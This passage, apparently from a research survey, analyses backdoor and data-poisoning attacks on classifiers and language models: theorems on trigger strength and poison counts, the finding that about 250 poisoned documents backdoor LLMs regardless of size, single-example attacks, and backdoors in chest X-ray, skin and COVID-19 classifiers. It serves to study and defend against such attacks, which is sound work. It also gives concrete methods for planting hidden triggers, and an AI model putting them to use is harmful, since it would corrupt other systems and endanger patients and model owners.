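A linear classifier works directly on the coordinates of its input, but the same construction applies to any model that computes a list of features and adds them up with weights. If the clean data leave some feature v at zero, and the patch switches that feature on without disturbing the features in use, the attacker's classifier is

$$\hat h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(s^*(x)+t\,\frac{2R}{a}\,v(x)\right)$$

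Here s\*(x) is the score behind the true rule, R is the largest size that score reaches on clean training data, a is the smallest value the patch gives v, and t is +1 or −1 for the target class. The last term is zero on clean inputs and at least 2R in size on patched ones, where it outweighs the true score. This is how a trigger detector overrides features such as the wheels and grey metal of a truck.

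Manoj and Blum show that an attacker doesn't need to know which features the clean data leave unused when there are many unused dimensions, because a random trigger will work. A random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any small part of it. If clean images occupied 10 of 3,072 dimensions, for example, only about 6% of the length of a typical random trigger would lie within those 10. The theorem requires d to be larger than s log(s/δ)/γ² by some constant factor, where the margin γ is the distance from the true boundary to the nearest clean input. The part of the trigger that affects the real task is then too small to move an input across the boundary.

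The result is relevant to the claim that backdoors take little effort, because it means the attacker doesn't need to study the owner's data. However, it assumes that the data lie exactly in a small flat subspace, and photographs do not.

A learner who knows the margin γ can sometimes detect an attack. Suppose every clean input must score at least 1 on its correct side, and the learner limits the length of the weight vector to 1/γ. A patch no longer than γ can then change a score by at most 1. For the backdoor to fit, the patch would have to raise a minus point's score from −1 or below to +1 or above, a change of at least 2. Given enough poisoned examples, the learner therefore cannot fit the whole training set, and the remaining error is a sign of the attack. This defence requires a short patch, and a bright yellow square may be too long for it to work.

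### How strict the impossibility result is

Manoj and Blum's tenth theorem rules out only attacks that can be made arbitrarily reliable while keeping the clean error arbitrarily small. It does not rule out weaker attacks, which real attackers would accept.

In the disc version of the example, the patch (0, 3) reduced clean accuracy by 10%. If the attacker adds (0, 30) instead, w₂ needs to be only a thirtieth of w₁, the boundary tilts by about 2 degrees, and roughly 1% of clean inputs are classified differently. The capacity is still zero and the attack still fails under the theorem's conditions, but an owner would probably not notice it.

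Seddik and Seddik give a more careful version. The two clouds of points in their model extend in every direction, so no dimension is unused, and they overlap, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. In one setting from their paper, as the poison fraction shrinks and the trigger grows to compensate, a purely linear classifier keeps its clean accuracy of about 93%, while their formula puts the limit on the attack success rate at about 98.5%. The attack can never reach 100%, in keeping with the tenth theorem, but it can still succeed on almost every triggered input.

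The theorem still describes a real constraint on the attacker. Where the clean data fill the space, adding a backdoor has a drawback, which can be lost accuracy, as in the disc, or the need for a trigger that is large compared with ordinary inputs.

### From the theorem to deep networks

A deep network almost certainly has some capacity to fit patched inputs. One could add a single neuron to an accurate network, have it respond only when the corner pixels match the yellow square, and connect it to "bird" with a large weight. This would change the network's output only on images that contain the square. Manoj and Blum also cite experiments in which networks learned randomly assigned labels, which shows that networks can store a great deal unrelated to the task.

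Fitting random labels does not show how much capacity a network has left after learning a real task. A network that has learned random labels for 50,000 photographs is useless for classifying new ones, whereas memorization capacity includes only what a network can store while still classifying clean data correctly. It also concerns whole sets of inputs, such as every possible truck with a yellow square, rather than single photographs. Nobody appears to have measured it for a deep network. Manoj and Blum's experiments with handwritten digits tested a way of detecting poisoned data, and Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), returns to the same framework.

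The poison count in the ninth theorem is also far too large to explain what happens in practice. If a network can label 50,000 images in every possible way, its VC dimension is at least 50,000. For a success rate of 90%, the formula then gives about 500,000 poisoned images, not counting the constant C. Chen and colleagues needed 57 for their purple sunglasses. These figures are consistent because the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the smallest one, but it does not explain why 57 suffice. Its proof relies on an argument from VC dimension, and Manoj and Blum note, in connection with another of their results, that such arguments do not explain how neural networks classify new data correctly.

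The gap matters because a network could fit 57 poisoned photographs without learning a backdoor, by memorizing each one separately from details such as the shape of a face or the light in a room. Its training error would be zero, but putting the sunglasses on anyone else would not change its output. Capacity alone doesn't explain why the network would learn the rule about sunglasses instead. The explanation has to come from training, where all 57 images push the weights towards the one pattern they share.

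The assumption of zero training error is another difficulty. A learner that only has to reach 99% accuracy on the 50,000 training images could disagree with the training labels of all 500 poisoned images and still meet that target. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, but owners may stop training early or train on randomly cropped images, and real datasets contain mislabelled and ambiguous pictures that no sound rule fits. Stopping early is still a poor defence, because Li and colleagues found that networks tend to fit the poisoned images first.

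Other theoretical work connects a learner's capacity with how easily a backdoor can be hidden. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse a game in which the attacker edits a finished classifier directly. One input is chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker must change the classifier's output on the trigger while changing it on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either the original classifier with an ordinary input or the altered classifier with the trigger, and must tell which.

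With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the 50% error rate of a blind guess. If the hypothesis class can assign every possible combination of labels to d points, the attacker can flip the label of only one of them, and the defender learns nothing from the labels of the others. The game involves no poisoned data, and its trigger is a single input instead of a pattern that works on any picture. Even so, it shows that a richer hypothesis class both leaves more room for a hidden rule and makes that rule harder to detect.

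### Whether depth matters

Linear classifiers, the simplest learners in common use, have no hidden layers. In the theory, they can carry a backdoor whenever the data leave a dimension unused. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) tested them on real photographs in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They trained logistic regression, a linear method, on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the training set poisoned, and compared it with the deep network ResNet-18 on the same two classes.

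Three patterns appeared in both. First, the most effective triggers lay along the directions in which the clean images vary least. In practice, these directions take the place of unused dimensions, since photographs leave few dimensions entirely empty but vary very little along many of them. Seddik and Seddik's formula for the linear case implies the same, although they state the reverse in their commentary on it.

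The second pattern was that clean accuracy rose as the attacker made the trigger in the training images stronger, much as the larger patch did less damage in the disc. The third was that the attack success rate first rose with the strength of the training trigger and then fell, when the trigger in use stayed at a fixed strength. For linear models trained with a squared penalty, Flynn and colleagues proved that the average weight on the trigger follows a curve of the form

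$$\frac{A\,\alpha}{B+C\,\alpha^2}$$

where α is the trigger strength in training and A, B and C are constants that depend on the data, the poison fraction and the training settings. The numerator dominates for weak triggers and the denominator for strong ones. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to fit that a small weight is enough, and that small weight does not respond much to a weaker trigger later. In the example, a learner that has fitted the patch (0, 30) with the smallest possible w₂ would ignore the patch (0, 3).

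The match between the two models shows that a model without depth can behave like a backdoored network. The two may still learn triggers by different steps, and the comparison covers only one pair of classes.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* also tested older learners, namely support vector machines and ridge classifiers, some with straight boundaries and some with curved ones. The tasks included telling the digit 7 from the digit 1 with 1,500 training images. The study varied how heavily training penalised complexity and gradually raised the weight of the poisoned examples from zero to that of the clean ones. In an illustration with a curved boundary, the classifier with the lighter penalty learned the backdoor while the poisoned examples still had little weight, whereas the one with the heavier penalty learned it only when they weighed as much as the clean ones.

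They explain this by noting that the decision boundary has to become more complex to fit the poisoned examples, which a strong enough penalty prevents. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's result on limited weights. In both cases the protection comes from restricting a learner that could otherwise fit the attacker's rule, and a shallow learner needs the restriction as much as a deep one.

Unused capacity, rather than depth, is therefore what makes a learner vulnerable, though learned features can make the attack easier. Many linear models have unused capacity, as does, in all likelihood, every large network. Vulnerability to backdoors is then a general property of a wider family than deep networks, but it depends on the data and the hypothesis class together.

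An owner who has only the poisoned training set would struggle to identify the unused capacity and remove it. In the plane, deleting the second coordinate would remove the backdoor, but the poisoned set contains a point at (−1, 3), so the owner has no reason to think that coordinate is idle. Similarly, five hundred yellow squares among 50,000 photographs look like any other rare but useful feature. Cutting capacity until the network ignores rare features can also make it perform worse on real data, where unusual examples are common. Manoj and Blum cite experiments in support of the view that a model must memorize such examples to do well.

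## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The attacker in the bird example poisoned 500 of 50,000 images, or 1%. Suppose the owner had collected 5 million images instead. The attacker would need to poison 50,000 of them if the attack depends on the fraction poisoned, but still only 500 if it depends on the number. Needing a fixed fraction would give large datasets some protection, whereas needing a fixed number would make them easier targets than small ones, because they draw on more sources that an outsider can reach.

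### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

The largest test of how many poisoned examples an attack needs used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion adjustable weights. Following a common rule, they trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the smallest models read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times.

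Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A backdoored model should write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

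With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size. With 100, no working backdoor appeared. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training set and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked equally well even though the poisoned fraction was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have hidden a real diluting effect of clean text. However, at each of the two smaller model sizes, a fourfold change in clean data made little difference, which is evidence against this. A second experiment provides further evidence. The researchers fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it would refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples,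 increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate. But the extra examples were harmless instructions. The researchers included exactly one harmful request to be refused for each poisoned example, so the clean examples that most directly opposed the backdoor never outnumbered the poisoned ones.

A third experiment varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5% while teaching a model to switch from English to German after three Latin-looking words. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, except that the model needed more of them when many were packed into the same batch. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and a batch provides only one step however many poisoned examples it holds.

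These counts cover only planting a backdoor, which may not survive the rest of training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors they planted early in training did not survive later fine-tuning. They tested only simple behaviours and leave open whether complicated ones need more examples.

All these experiments concern text generation, so 250 is not an estimate for image classifiers. An image classifier is usually trained on each example dozens of times, whereas the fine-tuning runs used each example once. A poisoned photograph therefore contributes to many more training steps than a poisoned fine-tuning example did. Whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set in both settings depends on how clean examples interfere with learning the trigger.

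### How clean data dilute a trigger

A short calculation shows when they interfere. Suppose the trigger adds α to some feature of an input, and the learner has a single weight w for that feature. Without the feature, the scores of the m poisoned examples fall short of what their false labels require by an amount Δ, so the learner can correct them by making wα equal to Δ. Among the N clean examples, the feature varies around zero with standard deviation s and has nothing to do with the class, so any weight on it adds error. A learner that minimises the total squared error then minimises

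$$N s^2 w^2 + m\,(\Delta - w\alpha)^2$$

and the best weight gives the trigger an effect of

$$w\alpha = \Delta\cdot\frac{m\alpha^2}{N s^2 + m\alpha^2}$$

If s is above zero, the learner has to compromise between the clean and the poisoned examples, and only the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, m/N, matters. With s = 1 and α = 10, the trigger has half its full effect when there is one poisoned example for every 100 clean ones. To reach that level, the attacker needs 500 poisoned examples if there are 50,000 clean ones, and 50,000 if there are 5 million.

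If s is zero, N disappears from the formula. No clean example contains the feature, so a weight on it doesn't increase the loss on clean examples, and even one poisoned example produces the full effect. Trainers often add a penalty λw² to keep weights small, and λ then replaces Ns². The number of poisoned examples matters again, but the number of clean examples does not, unless the trainer increases the penalty as the dataset grows.

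This explains why theories of backdoors differ on how many poisoned examples an attack needs. The learner in Manoj and Blum's framework fits every training example exactly, so it cannot get a few poisoned examples wrong to do slightly better on many clean ones. The number of poisoned examples in their theorem therefore does not depend on the amount of clean data. A learner that minimizes its average error can get the poisoned examples wrong, and will do so if they are rare and the feature is common.

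The language models did not reproduce their training text exactly, so they were averaging too. But the trigger phrases rarely occur in ordinary text, so these models are close to the case where s is zero. This could explain why 20 times as much clean text made no difference, although Souly and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Where the clean data are thinnest

The calculation agrees with Flynn and colleagues' finding on photographs that triggers work best along directions in which clean images vary little. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for two classes. The attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, adds a fixed trigger to it and gives it the target label. The paper defines the attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the model's errors on clean and on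 triggered inputs both shrink as fast as the errors of a model trained on clean data.

If each class follows a normal distribution, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction of least variance. More generally, the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. Adding the trigger then moves inputs to a region with few clean ones, so the model can learn a different label for them with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

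The trigger also has to be long enough. For bell-shaped clouds, the attack succeeds if the squared length of the trigger is above some multiple of ln n, where n is the size of the training set, and fails if it is below some smaller multiple. The required length grows with n because the clean model improves with more data and the backdoored model has to keep up with it, so fewer clean points may overlap with the triggered ones. The growth is slow. Going from 50,000 to 5 million examples raises ln n from 10.8 to 15.4, which lengthens the required trigger by about 19%. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds.

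Wang and colleagues put a small square patch in the corner of handwritten digit images, where clean images are black, and poisoned 5% of the training set. With a patch of brightness 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, the network gave the target label to 72% of triggered images. This rose to 91% at brightness 3 and 99% at brightness 30. Accuracy on clean images was only 82% with the faintest patch, compared with 99% with the brightest.

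Brighter patches worked better, as the researchers had predicted. But the corner is almost an unused direction, so even the faintest patch there should eventually succeed. The theorem applies as the dataset grows without limit, whereas a network trained for a limited time learns a faint pattern slowly. Wang and colleagues ran the same test on CIFAR-10, but those results are harder to interpret because the patch replaced the pixels under it, and a nearly black patch is a large change in a bright photograph.

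Their theorems about the trigger hold the poison fraction ρ fixed, so they do not show that a tiny fraction is enough. Their upper limit on the error for triggered inputs contains the term

$$\frac{r}{\rho}$$

where r is the model's average loss over clean and poisoned inputs together. The division by ρ allows for the worst case, in which all of that loss falls on the poisoned inputs. With an average loss of 0.001 and 1% poison, the loss on triggered inputs could be as high as 0.1. With 0.01% poison, the limit would be 10, which is useless if the loss cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues left open when an attack can succeed as the fraction shrinks towards zero, and expected the answer to depend on both the data and the learning method.

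### Frozen and learned features

A network can learn in two ways. In lazy learning, its internal features stay close to their random starting values, and training mostly adjusts how the network combines them. In feature learning, the features change to suit the data. Seddik and Seddik used their artificial neuron, with and without its learned feature, to calculate how much stronger a trigger must become in each case as the poison fraction shrinks.

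Without the learned feature, the same trade-off applies as in the calculation above. To keep the effect of a trigger of strength α constant, the attacker must keep the poison fraction times α² constant, so the required strength scales as the fraction to the power −1/2. The learned feature squares its input, so the trigger registers as α². The attacker must then keep the fraction times α⁴ constant, so the required strength scales as the fraction to the power −1/4 and rises more slowly as the fraction shrinks.

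Their full formulas are

$$\alpha_{\text{frozen}}=\frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,\pi}}\qquad\qquad \alpha_{\text{learned}}=\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{4\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,\pi}\right)^{1/4}$$

with

$$\kappa=\frac{S\,(S+z)}{1+2S^2}$$

Here π is the poisoned share of the source class, which makes up half the data. S is half the distance between the two class centres, measured in standard deviations. z depends on the attack success rate the attacker wants, and is 1.28 for a rate of 90%. T converts the trigger's strength into standard deviations of the clean data.

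With S = 1.5 and T = 1, a classifier classifies about 93% of clean inputs correctly, and κ = 1.5 × 2.78 / 5.5 ≈ 0.76. A 90% success rate then requires the following trigger strengths.

| Poisoned share of the source class | Frozen features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

The class centres are only 3 units apart on this scale. A trigger of strength 19 moves an input more than six times that distance, and one of strength 251 moves it more than 80 times that distance. Pixels have a limited range, so triggers this strong are possible in real images only along directions where clean images hardly vary.

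The formula for T expresses this dependence on direction. It is

$$T=\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

where v is the trigger's direction and Σ describes how the clean data vary within a class. If v is one of the main directions of variation, with standard deviation s, then T is simply 1/s. Doubling s halves T and doubles the strength the attacker needs. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, though not with Seddik and Seddik's own commentary. In their tests based on images, Seddik and Seddik placed the trigger along the direction of greatest variance to imitate a stealthy attacker. By their formula, that was the most expensive direction they could have chosen.

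The tests provide less evidence about images than they appear to. The graphs of required trigger strength include points marked "practice", which closely follow the predicted powers of −1/2 and −1/4. But as in their digit example, Seddik and Seddik fitted the neuron to random points from bell-shaped clouds, not to images, so the test confirms the algebra only on data that satisfy its main assumption. The poison fractions ranged from 1% to 36%, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations. Their comparison of full networks is better evidence, but they do not describe the network's architecture.

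The power of −1/4 also comes from using a squared feature. By the same reasoning, a feature that cubed its input would give −1/6. The neurons in most deep networks output zero until their input passes a threshold, and training could set that threshold above any input that clean data produce. Such a detector would never respond to a clean example, so clean data would not dilute it.

Seddik and Seddik's result does not explain the constant poison count in language models, although they present it as an explanation. For a trigger of fixed strength, their formulas require a fixed fraction of the training data to be poisoned. Souly and colleagues usually trained their largest model on about 22 times as much data as their smallest. Under these formulas, an attacker using 250 documents to backdoor each model would need a trigger about 4.7 times as strong for the larger one if features are frozen,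 and about 2.2 times as strong if features are learned. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger for larger models.

### A single poisoned example

An attacker can make up for a tiny fraction with a very strong trigger. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, took this as far as it goes and proved that one poisoned example can be enough. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed an attacker who knew the entire clean dataset or its exact distribution. Here the attacker has to know only some general facts about the training:

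- the number of training examples, n, and an upper limit R on the length of an input (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers);
- the model's architecture, the training method and the weight the trainer gives to errors;
- the range of the model's outputs.

The attacker must also be able to query the finished model if it predicts a number instead of a class. For a deep network, the attacker needs a limit on how quickly the network's output changes near the poisoned example.

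The attacker picks a direction at random, places one example at distance r along it and gives it the target label. As with Manoj and Blum's random triggers, this direction will be almost perpendicular to every clean input if there are many dimensions. Let τ be an upper limit on the overlap, measured as the cosine of the angle. The learner is a linear classifier with weights f that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert f\rVert^2+C\sum_i \max\big(0,\;1-y_i\,f\cdot x_i\big)$$

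where each label y is +1 or −1 and C is the weight given to errors. An example adds nothing to the sum once its score reaches 1 on the correct side. At the minimum, each example that still adds something contributes Cyx to the weights f. If the poisoned example were one of these, its score would be at least

$$C\,\big(r^2-n\tau R\,r\big)$$

The first term is the contribution of the poisoned example itself, and the second is the most that n clean examples could subtract. If r is large enough, this expression exceeds 1, but then the poisoned example would already have reached the score it needs and would add nothing. The learner must therefore have learned it whenever

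$$r>\frac12\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+\frac4C}\right)$$

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the poisoned example to any input.

The required length grows in proportion to n, so the attacker compensates for the dilution with a longer example instead of more examples. A random direction has a 95% probability of overlapping with every CIFAR-10 training image by less than τ when τ is about 0.09. The poisoned example would then have to be more than 4,000 times as long as the longest clean image. This is a worst case, because the formula allows for every clean image pulling the weights in the same direction.

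If the attacker knows a direction in which the clean data have no component, the poisoned example needs a length of only 1/√C, which does not depend on n. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the resulting linear model gives the same output as a model without the backdoor on every clean input.

The proof extends to networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their summed input is negative. It requires very wide layers and weights that stay close to their random starting values, so it applies mainly to lazy learning. The neurons also cannot have constant terms, which means that doubling an input doubles the network's output. The attacker exploits this by adding a multiple of the poisoned example large enough to make the original input a small disturbance. The network then responds almost as if it had received only the poisoned example. The proof shows that depth does not protect a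 network, but it does not cover feature learning, which most practical networks rely on.

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven real datasets, including spam, phishing websites, forest cover and voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease. The image tasks were to distinguish odd digits from even ones, using 1,000 training images, and vehicles from animals, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In every classification task, one poisoned training example made the model assign the target label to all test inputs containing the trigger, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same or fell modestly.

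The examples were also far shorter than the formula requires. For CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image. The trigger was about four times that length, more than turning every pixel from black to white would produce. No photograph could contain it, so this attack would work only if someone feeds numbers directly into the classifier. For the spam data, both the example and the trigger were within the range of ordinary inputs.

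The researchers state that they did not study whether an owner could detect the attack. A simple limit on length would catch an example as large as the theorem requires. It would miss the smaller one used for CIFAR-10, but that example is a random direction in the space of images, so it looks like static, and anyone who checked it would see that it showed neither a vehicle nor an animal.

### Triggers that clean photographs already contain

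For photographs, the number of poisoned images needed depends on how often clean images set off the same detector. A yellow square in one corner is rare in clean images, so adding more of them should hardly weaken that trigger. Sunglasses are common, and a face-recognition dataset will include photographs of people wearing them, labelled with their real names. Suppose one clean photograph in 1,000 shows sunglasses, and the detector outputs 1 for these and 0 for the rest. Then s² is about 0.001, and the trigger has half its full effect when there are as many poisoned photographs as clean ones with sunglasses. That means about 600 in a collection of 600,000 and 6,000 in a collection of 6 million, so the attacker again needs a fixed fraction, though a small one.

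Chen and colleagues needed only 57 poisoned images for their purple sunglasses trigger. Based on the calculation, this may be because few clean photographs can have contained purple glasses of the same shape in the same position. An attacker who wants a trigger sold in any shop may therefore have to poison more images than one who invents an unusual pattern.

The direct test is to keep the number of poisoned images fixed and add clean ones. Li and Liu's digit experiments did this on a small scale, and the extra clean images did not weaken the attack, though they also lengthened the training. These results are consistent with those for text, but they cover a much narrower range of sizes and use very simple images.

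If an attack needed the same number of poisoned images regardless of the dataset's size, large datasets would also be more exposed than small ones. For example, 250 poisoned images would make up 0.005% of a dataset of 5 million photographs from the web, but 5% of an archive of 5,000. An outsider would find it hard to supply so large a share of the archive, and its owner would be more likely to notice.

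## Backdoors in medical image classifiers

An archive of 5,000 scans is smaller than a web collection. Its images also look different, and networks often perform a different kind of task on them, so attacks that work on pictures of birds, road signs and faces may not work on X-rays.

### What changes with a scan

Most scans are greyscale, so a trigger can stand out only by being lighter or darker than its surroundings. X-rays already contain black margins and white letters, and networks sometimes learn such hospital markers by accident. One scan can also show several diseases, so the network gives a separate probability for each instead of picking a single class. The attacker then has to choose an output for every disease.

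Medical datasets also tend to be small and unbalanced, with few examples of rare diseases, and the signs of disease can be faint. In *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, Matsuo and Takemoto (2021) note that few radiologists could accurately recognise COVID-19 on a chest X-ray because it looks so much like other kinds of pneumonia.

Faint signs of disease could help or hinder an attacker. In Li and Liu's theory, the trigger competes with the genuine features, so a solid square should easily dominate a slight shadow on a lung. But when two diseases look almost alike, the false labels may also shift the boundary between them, and the owner would see accuracy on clean images fall.

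Preprocessing can remove a trigger. If a hospital shrinks a scan from 1,000 pixels across to 224, a square trigger three pixels wide becomes about two thirds of a pixel wide. In CT, the scanner records raw measurements and a program reconstructs the picture from them. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore studied triggers that the attacker puts into the measurements rather than the finished picture.

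### A black square on a chest X-ray

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) believed that *Explainability Matters* was the first study of backdoors in a task with several labels per image. They trained DenseNet-121, a deep convolutional network, on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each image has a yes-or-no label for each of 14 diseases.

Their attacker adds images to the training set without knowing how the owner will preprocess them, what training settings the owner will use, or how long training will last. They suggest a financial motive, since insurers pay and regulators approve drugs and devices partly on the basis of diagnoses. They cite an estimate that fraud accounts for 3% to 15% of the $3.3 trillion the United States spends on health care each year.

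The trigger was a square of black pixels in the centre of the image, ranging in size from one pixel to four by four. In one variant, it appeared at a random position. The false label marked one target disease as present and the other 13 as absent. The researchers poisoned 40% of the training images and trained each network four times from different random starting points.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if a triggered image did not show the target disease but the network gave that disease a probability of at least 0.6. They also reported results at a stricter threshold of 0.9. Because these success rates cover only the target disease, they added three measures based on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0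 is perfect. They treated each disease in each image as a separate case and pooled the cases for all 14 diseases.

- AUROC-NN compares the network's output on clean images with the true labels. The attacker wants it to stay as high as in a network without a backdoor.
- AUROC-TT compares the output on triggered images with the attacker's false labels. The attacker wants it to be high.
- AUROC-TN compares the output on triggered images with the true labels. The attacker wants it to be low, because the trigger should hide what the patient really has.

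The next table gives the highest value each measure reached in any epoch, averaged over the four runs.

| Measure | Clean control | One black pixel | 3 × 3 black pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, threshold 0.6 | 0.574 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Attack success rate, threshold 0.9 | 0.268 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| AUROC-TT | 0.852 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AUROC-NN | 0.846 | 0.824 | 0.851 |
| AUROC-TN | 0.848 | 0.824 | 0.704 |

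With the 3 × 3 square, the attack appears to succeed almost every time without reducing performance on clean images. The position of the square hardly mattered. At random positions, the success rate at the lower threshold ranged from 0.963 in the worst epoch to 0.994 in the best.

### What the maxima hide

The success rate and the clean AUROC may have peaked in different epochs, so these figures may not describe any single network. An owner keeps the network from one epoch, and an attacker who only supplies images cannot choose which.

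With the 3 × 3 square in the centre, the network would have had a working backdoor whichever epoch the owner chose. The success rate at the 0.6 threshold never fell below 0.994 on average, and the clean AUROC never fell below 0.813. The only weak epoch was at the 0.9 threshold, where the success rate was 0.674.

The single pixel is far less convincing, because it can work in some epochs but the attacker cannot rely on it. The maximum AUROC-TN, which is the attacker's worst result, was 0.824, the same as the maximum for clean images. In at least one epoch, then, the network probably ranked diseases about as well with the trigger as without it. The perfect success rate must come from a different epoch. Both maximums were also 0.824 for the 2 × 2 square, and the minimum success rate rose sharply only when the square reached 3 × 3.

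The control results are also odd, because even without a backdoor, the target disease got a probability of at least 0.6 in 57% of the cases that did not show it. The standard deviation across the four runs was 27 percentage points. Since the 57% is also a maximum over epochs, it may come from early in training, when the probabilities were still erratic. Even so, a success rate of 99.9% is weaker evidence when the control can reach 57%. The drop in AUROC-TN from 0.848 to 0.704 is better evidence that the trigger changed the diagnoses.

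The largest weakness is the amount of poisoned data, because few outsiders could alter 40% of a hospital's training images, or 32,000 X-rays in a set of 80,000. The target disease would also appear in at least 40% of the labels, usually on its own, so anyone who counted diagnoses could notice. The experiment shows that a network can learn a small trigger from X-rays with several labels, but not that the attack works with little poisoned data.

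An attacker who wanted only a few false diagnoses could use a backdoor without much changing the classifier's overall performance figures. Nwadike and colleagues mixed triggered images into the test set, and the highest AUROC they recorded was 0.852 when 0.1% of the images had the trigger, 0.847 when 1% did, and 0.761 when 10% did.

### Triggers without a patch

A black square is a poor trigger for some medical tasks. In segmentation, for example, the network gives every pixel a label such as "kidney" or "tumour", and the square covers some of those pixels. In *FIBA*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) designed a trigger that leaves every structure in place.

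Their method uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves of light and dark. The amplitude of a wave is its strength, and its phase determines where its crests fall. The phases hold most of the information about shapes, so the attacker keeps them. The attacker then mixes the scan's amplitudes with those of an unrelated photograph:

$$A_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{scan}}+\alpha\,A_{\text{photo}}$$

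This applies only to the broadest waves, and α was 0.15 or 0.20. Reversing the transform gives a scan with slightly different shading.

The first test was to sort 25,331 close-up photographs of skin into eight diagnoses. The target class was actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data and trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

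| Trigger on skin images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.15% | – |
| White patch, 6 × 6 pixels | 86.07% | 99.85% |
| Second image blended in at low strength | 85.93% | 99.92% |
| Slight warping | 85.33% | 99.35% |
| Altered amplitudes | 85.43% | 99.53% |

All four triggers worked almost perfectly, even though training included random flips and rotations. The plain patch did slightly better than the new method, but the new method's trigger is harder to see. The new method also had success rates above 99% for each of the other seven target classes. Cutting α to 0.05 lowered the rate only to 94.9%.

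At first, however, amplitudes from other photographs also set off the backdoor 83% of the time, which suggests that the network had largely learned to detect the mixing itself rather than one particular photograph. To correct this, Feng and colleagues trained it on further scans mixed with other photographs but labelled correctly, and the rate of false activations fell to 7%. They controlled how many of these scans went into each training batch, which someone who only contributes images cannot do. Such a person could still add the extra scans, but that would raise the altered share of the data from 10% to 20%.

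The other two tasks were harder to attack. For kidney tumours, the researchers used CT scans from 210 patients and poisoned 30% of the training data to try to make the network label tumours as healthy kidney. The network mislabelled 71.4% of tumour pixels this way, compared with 59.0% for the patch and 21.7% for the warping. The researchers don't report this rate for a network without a backdoor, which would also mislabel some tumour pixels. A better measure is overlap, the area shared by the tumour the network marks and the real one, divided by their combined area. In the backdoored network, overlap fell from 54.5% on clean scans to 21.0% on scans with the trigger.

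In the endoscopy task, the network had to draw boxes around visual defects in 2,147 video frames, and the trigger was meant to make it label the defects as surgical instruments. With 20% of the data poisoned, this worked for only 16.6% of the boxes. Blending in a whole image worked for 16.3%, and the patch for 10.5%. The network was poor at finding these defects even without a backdoor, so the task may have been a bad test. Still, all four attacks had almost always succeeded on skin images but largely failed here. Unlike a classifier, which gives only one answer per image for the trigger to change, a detector gives a separate answer for every object it finds.

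### COVID-19 and a small class

Matsuo and Takemoto attacked COVID-Net, an open-source network that other people were already building on. It sorted chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They downloaded its most accurate version, which classified 94.3% of test images correctly, and trained it further on 6,978 X-rays from its public dataset. On 698 of these, or 10%, they painted a nearly white square in the lower right corner. The square was 5 pixels wide, about 1% of the image's 480-pixel width.

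| Target class | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.7% | 99.3% |
| Other pneumonia | 78.7% | 99.3% |
| COVID-19 | 87.3% | 100.0% |

These success rates include test images that already belonged to the target class, but this makes little difference here. A rate of 99.3% is 149 of 150 test images. At most 50 of those belonged to the target class, so the trigger made the classifier assign at least 99 of the other 100 to it.

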